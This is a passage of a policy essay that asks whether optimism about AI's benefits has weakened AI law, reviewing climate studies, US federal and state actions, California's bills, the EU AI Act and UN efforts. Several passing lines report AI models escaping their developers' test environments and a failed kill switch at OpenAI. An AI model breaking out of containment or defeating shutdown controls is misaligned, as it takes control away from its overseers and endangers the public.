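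The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey supports part of her argument. It found that 57% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 17% expect the same for the country overall. Since 65% want more regulation, at least 22% must both expect medical benefits and want more rules. Emma Pierson, who faces a high risk of cancer herself, holds similar views. So people can expect medical benefits from AI without becoming less willing to regulate it.

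It is harder to tell whether lost purpose is the reason. Some people may not believe the promises. Participants in the Engagious test doubted many of the health claims in a techno-optimistic script, but this is weak evidence because the consultancy treated that script as the opposition's case and called its arguments weak. Others may have practical objections to data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when pollsters offered the same centre with mandatory safeguards. The institute campaigns for AI rules, so it has an interest in this result. But if most opponents feared that machines would make them unnecessary, safeguards on a data centre should not have reassured so many of them.

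### Faith in technology and the climate

Climate research gives critics stronger evidence that techno-optimism reduces effort. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* uses a survey of 23,395 people in the Netherlands and defines techno-optimists as those who think technological innovation alone is enough to deal with climate change. The survey asked whether people would contribute 1% of their household's monthly income to help address the problem. The researchers estimate that techno-optimism lowers the probability that someone is willing to contribute by 18.7%. The effect was much smaller on the political right, where few people were willing anyway.

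The study did not randomly assign people's optimism about technology, so its estimate depends on a structural causal model. Researchers using this method state which factors they think influence which others, then adjust for any that could affect both optimism and willingness to pay, such as political views. The result is causal only if their assumptions are right and they have left out nothing important. It could be misleading if people who dislike paying first decide to keep their €40 and then convince themselves that inventors will solve the problem.

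Even experts show a similar pattern. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* covers 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who expected technology to largely solve the problems climate change causes were 28% less likely to take civic action on the climate, and 20% less likely to make lifestyle changes with a large effect on emissions. This is a correlation, and techno-optimism was more common among scientists with right-leaning views, who might have been less active anyway. The researchers emailed more than 250,000 academics and fewer than one in twenty took part, so those who care most about the climate may be overrepresented.

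Experiments have had mixed results. In *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, hopeful messages about the environment led people to behave in more environmentally friendly ways. People may be more willing to help when they hope a problem can be solved than when they trust technology to solve it for them.

Solar geoengineering is a closer test of moral hazard, because it is a technical fix that might tempt people to stop cutting emissions. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) gave information about geoengineering to a random half of 1,571 Americans. They then asked everyone how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Moral hazard should have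 lowered support for the tax among those who read about geoengineering, but 68.7% of them supported it, compared with 65.5% of the others.

That difference of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for other factors, Cherry and colleagues estimated a statistically significant effect of 3.5 points. But they adjusted for people's views on how well the tax would work and how much it would hurt the local economy, which they had asked about after giving out the information. If the information changed those views, adjusting for them can distort the estimate of its effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large moral hazard than evidence that geoengineering makes people keener on a carbon tax.

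The increase came from people with egalitarian or communitarian values. Among egalitarians, support rose from about 80% to 86%, while among people who prefer clear social hierarchies it stayed at about 46%. This may be because the prospect of dimming the sun makes climate change seem more serious. News about AI's benefits could have a similar effect. Someone who hears that AI will fit a century of medical progress into a decade may conclude that anything so powerful needs strict rules.

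Earlier studies of geoengineering, which Cherry and colleagues review, also had mixed results. In one, information about geoengineering made no difference to support for cutting emissions, and in another it made people more willing to pay to offset their own. But the information reduced support for cutting emissions when researchers presented geoengineering as a major solution to climate change. This last result may help explain why the Dutch study found a clearer effect than the experiments on AI. The Dutch techno-optimists believed that technology was enough by itself, whereas the hopeful text about AI and buildings attributed the largest savings to AI combined with policy and clean power, so its readers had little reason to think that AI would make policy unnecessary.

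Stronger claims about AI's benefits might therefore weaken support for rules more. But a voter who expects AI to solve climate change has a reason to oppose testing new models only if she also thinks testing would delay the solution. Accelerationists say it would, but neither of the AI experiments measured whether that claim persuades people.

People may also overestimate how easily hope weakens other people's efforts. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* reports a British experiment in which participants who read an argument that geoengineering would create moral hazard became slightly more likely to expect it to make other people less willing to change their behaviour. They had not seen anyone react that way. Critics who assume that hopeful voters want weak AI rules may be making a similar mistake.

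## Whether optimism has weakened AI law

Voters who are hopeful about AI may want slightly fewer rules, but officials write the laws, so critics of techno-optimism also have to show that officials weakened the law because they expected so much from AI. This requires asking what reasons officials gave for a decision, what else could explain it, and what they would have done if they had expected less from AI. The last answer is always partly a guess, but a better one when the same official decided two similar questions.

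It also matters what officials were hopeful about, because many politicians talk more about jobs, growth and military strength than about curing disease or fixing the climate.

### How a story might become a law

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about AI's future narrow the policies governments consider. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with a warning about extinction from Yudkowsky's institute and a statement from a research group concerned with present harms. All three present the future as largely fixed unless people do what the writers recommend. They then looked for similar assumptions in government policy, and they see a shift towards accelerationism in President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which described a need to "act decisively to retain global leadership".

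A resemblance between two texts does not show that one influenced the other. Suppose a senator opposes a testing bill because it would cost a company in his state money, and in his speech he borrows a line from Andreessen about the lives AI will save. A colleague who sincerely believes that line might give the same speech. Nobody could tell from the transcripts which of them believed it, or how either would have voted if Andreessen had never written his manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

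A study by Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Yet France and Germany are subject to the European Union's AI Act, while the United States has no comparable federal law. Because all four governments presented AI this way, their shared view cannot by itself explain why their laws differ.

### From Bletchley to Paris

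In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park and agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. The third such summit, held in Paris in February 2025, had "action" in its title instead of "safety". According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), many who attended thought it was more like a trade show for AI than a meeting about managing it. Britain and the United States later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

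At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, gave both optimism about AI and competition as reasons not to regulate it strictly. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and he listed health care among its uses. He also said that strict rules would protect established companies from new rivals, and that the United States intended to keep its lead.

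Other things had changed too. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, after campaigning on a promise to repeal his predecessor's AI order, and France wanted to attract investment in data centres. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, but Britain's refusal doesn't suggest optimism, since it complained that the declaration contained too little about national security.

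The change of tone is good evidence that governments' priorities had shifted, but it is not as good evidence that AI law had weakened, because neither summit's declaration was binding. Britain's AISI also kept testing models for dangerous abilities after it was renamed.

### Repeal and intervention in Washington

President Biden's order of October 2023 legally required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump removed that duty when he revoked the order on the first day of his second term. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, and proposed to remove regulations that stood in the way. But the plan was titled *Winning the Race*, so it offered rivalry as well as hope as a reason for removing them. It also recommended checking orders for synthetic DNA,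 which suggests that the administration took some dangers seriously.

Events in 2026 help to separate the motives, because the administration stayed hopeful about AI while the dangers became more obvious. As models became better at hacking, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of models before release. By July officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the government approved releases. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken by the change.

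Optimistic officials can therefore intervene once they see a threat to national security, but these officials did so without a new law and largely out of public view. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its framework in August but did not publish it. That month, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in a letter that Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small government division that assesses new models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Such a system can burden companies and still protect the public poorly, because nobody outside the government can check what it tests for or whether it acts on the results.

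In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this with the position of other governments, even China's. A few days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". It calls for several layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

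The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

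The accord is probably the best single piece of evidence that optimism has weakened AI law. It came after a run of alarming safety failures, when public pressure for binding rules was strong, but the president chose voluntary promises instead. At the same event he backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). However, Basu writes that Trump sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so he might resist binding rules even if he doubted that AI would cure diseases.

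### The attempts to override state laws

With no comprehensive federal AI law, American states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the ban would have overridden all state laws written specifically for AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

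The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many opponents also had reasons unrelated to how much they expected from AI. Republican governors did not want Washington to overrule their states, and Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians. Federalism gave politicians who disagreed about AI a common reason to defend state laws.

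In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed judges to strike those laws down or Congress to override them. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the White House's later policy framework calls for Congress to pass light, uniform federal rules but would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud and child protection.

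Proposals in Congress changed considerably within a year. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but it would also create federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it could displace all three state laws on developers of the most advanced models. LawAI opposed the draft but thought a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat more power.

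Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, commission independent audits and report incidents, under a single national standard. In the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office (2026), the bill's sponsors give both hopeful and fearful reasons for it. Obernolte wants to protect Americans without undermining innovation, while Erin Houchin, another Republican, cites an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

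Obernolte's change of position is evidence against the simple claim that optimism has weakened AI law, since he still talks about American leadership and innovation but now supports audits. It is unclear whether the bill would strengthen the law overall, because that depends on whether its federal duties would do more than the state rules it would replace.

*Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego has asked for a special Senate committee on AI, according to his office.

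The president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour light rules. If so, one president's hopes for AI could affect the law more than those of millions of voters.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

California is a better comparison, because the same governor decided on two similar bills a year apart. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and, from January 2026, pay for a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, and Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

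Newsom argued in his veto message that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a rule based on cost and size could give the public false confidence. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do, and he worried about curbing innovation that serves the public good. The last reason is a form of optimism, but someone who expected little benefit from AI could also hold the other two.

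In September 2025, Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them. Between the two decisions, an expert group he had appointed recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. If hope for AI had made Newsom oppose all safety rules, he would have vetoed both bills. Hope, or fear of driving companies away, may still have affected how strict a law he would accept.

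The veto delayed yearly outside audits by at least two years, since no state requires them until the Illinois requirement starts in 2028. A legal duty to be able to shut models down might also have led OpenAI to find the fault in its kill switch before the switch failed in September 2026, when one of the company's models got out.

| Law | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety procedures, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
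| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety procedures, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models, and assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
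| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks and provide human oversight in areas such as hiring and credit | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. New York's legislature had allowed $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. A law that looks like a defeat for the optimists can therefore still leave companies with little to fear from breaking it.

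The state laws count against the charge in one respect, because they imposed new duties despite official optimism. California and New York passed them while the federal government was promising a golden age of AI and trying to stop states from regulating it.

### The European postponement

The EU has much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got out of test environments.

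But in July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, which include systems that rank job applicants. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. If such a system wrongly rejects an applicant next spring, she will therefore lack protections that legislators had promised her.

The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that sells hiring software cannot easily comply with a general duty of accuracy if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. European leaders also worried that the cost of compliance would make their companies less competitive with American and Chinese ones. They were assuming that AI would be economically important, so optimism may have played some part.

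If general optimism about AI had been the main cause, the EU might also have postponed its powers over the most advanced models. Instead, it let those powers begin on schedule, and the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people. Late standards and compliance costs explain this pattern better. Another reason to revise the AI Act, given by Oldenburg and Papyshev, is that its fixed categories assume officials can identify risky uses in advance. A pessimist about AI could share this doubt about whether the rules will work.

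### Competition with China, and money

American officials often say that strict rules would let China win the AI race. The argument is hard to separate from optimism, because people race only for technology they expect to be useful. But someone could want to win mainly because they fear what China would do with a superintelligence. Amodei shares that fear and still asks for stricter rules in the United States.

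In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Commercial interests explain that decision better than rivalry with China does, since a government concerned only with staying ahead would probably have refused. They may also explain some of the administration's resistance to regulation.

Companies have spent heavily to influence AI law. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

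Optimism and financial interest may both motivate opposition to AI laws. Andreessen seems to believe what he wrote about saving lives, and he also profits when AI companies grow. If his firm's donations help to defeat a bill, his optimism may have weakened the law even if no legislator shares it. But a donor who cared only about profit would have supported the same candidates. To separate the two motives, researchers would need cases where they conflict, such as an optimist who opposes a rule that would benefit his own company.

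Lobbying has limits too. The Trump administration controlled access to new models in 2026 despite the industry's support for Trump, and Newsom signed SB 53 despite opposition from some technology companies. Still, lobbying and rivalry together explain more of the American record than hope for cures does, because they account for the decisions in which nobody mentioned medicine or the climate. Optimism probably mattered most by making weak rules easier to defend, since it is easier for a politician to tell voters that a rule would delay cures than that it would cost a donor money.

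### International agreements

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, combines hope for AI with demands for control, as Amodei does. In September 2026 he said AI had enormous potential to strengthen health systems and climate resilience, but also listed runaway AI among three existential threats. He said isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

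At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

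The countries at the summit also wanted AI's benefits. In their joint statement, they asked governments and companies to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Participants proposed shared regional computing power and urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced AI under human control.

Guterres can ask for a framework but cannot impose one. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, all wealthy, had joined all seven major international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. He thinks major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War.

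Smaller agreements are easier to reach but require less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

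The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement. Their absence greatly limits what it can do, but it is poor evidence that optimism kept them away. Google and Meta had already promised outside audits in the White House accord. Company leaders disagree about the pace of AI. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the heads of Nvidia and Meta want full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urge a slowdown. All five companies signed the White House accord despite this disagreement, so a signature on a voluntary agreement is weak evidence of what a company hopes or fears.

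### Whether few rules may be the right number

Even if optimism did weaken some of these laws, optimists can reply that the weaker laws were better. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, wants rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Chesterman, who is not arguing for fewer rules, gives an example of the harm that restrictions can do. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restricting it in 2001. He gives social media as an example of the opposite mistake, because governments are still struggling with its harms after two decades of inaction.

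The reply is fairly convincing for Europe's high-risk rules. If the standards are not ready, a small company might spend a year's profit on lawyers and still not know whether its hiring software is lawful. A short delay could produce better compliance at lower cost, though job applicants would have less protection until the rules applied. Newsom's objection to SB 1047's cost threshold also has some merit, but it is a better reason to add a test of what models can do than to leave the most expensive models without audits.

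The lack of enforceable federal audits for the most advanced models is harder to defend. The White House asked for outside audits and the companies agreed to them, so both evidently think the audits are worthwhile. A law requiring them would place little extra burden on a company that keeps its promise. Optimists could answer that a law might lock in a poor auditing method before anyone knows which methods work, but Congress could let a regulator update the method. Under the accord, an auditor who found that a company could not shut down a dangerous model would have no legal power to make the company stop training.
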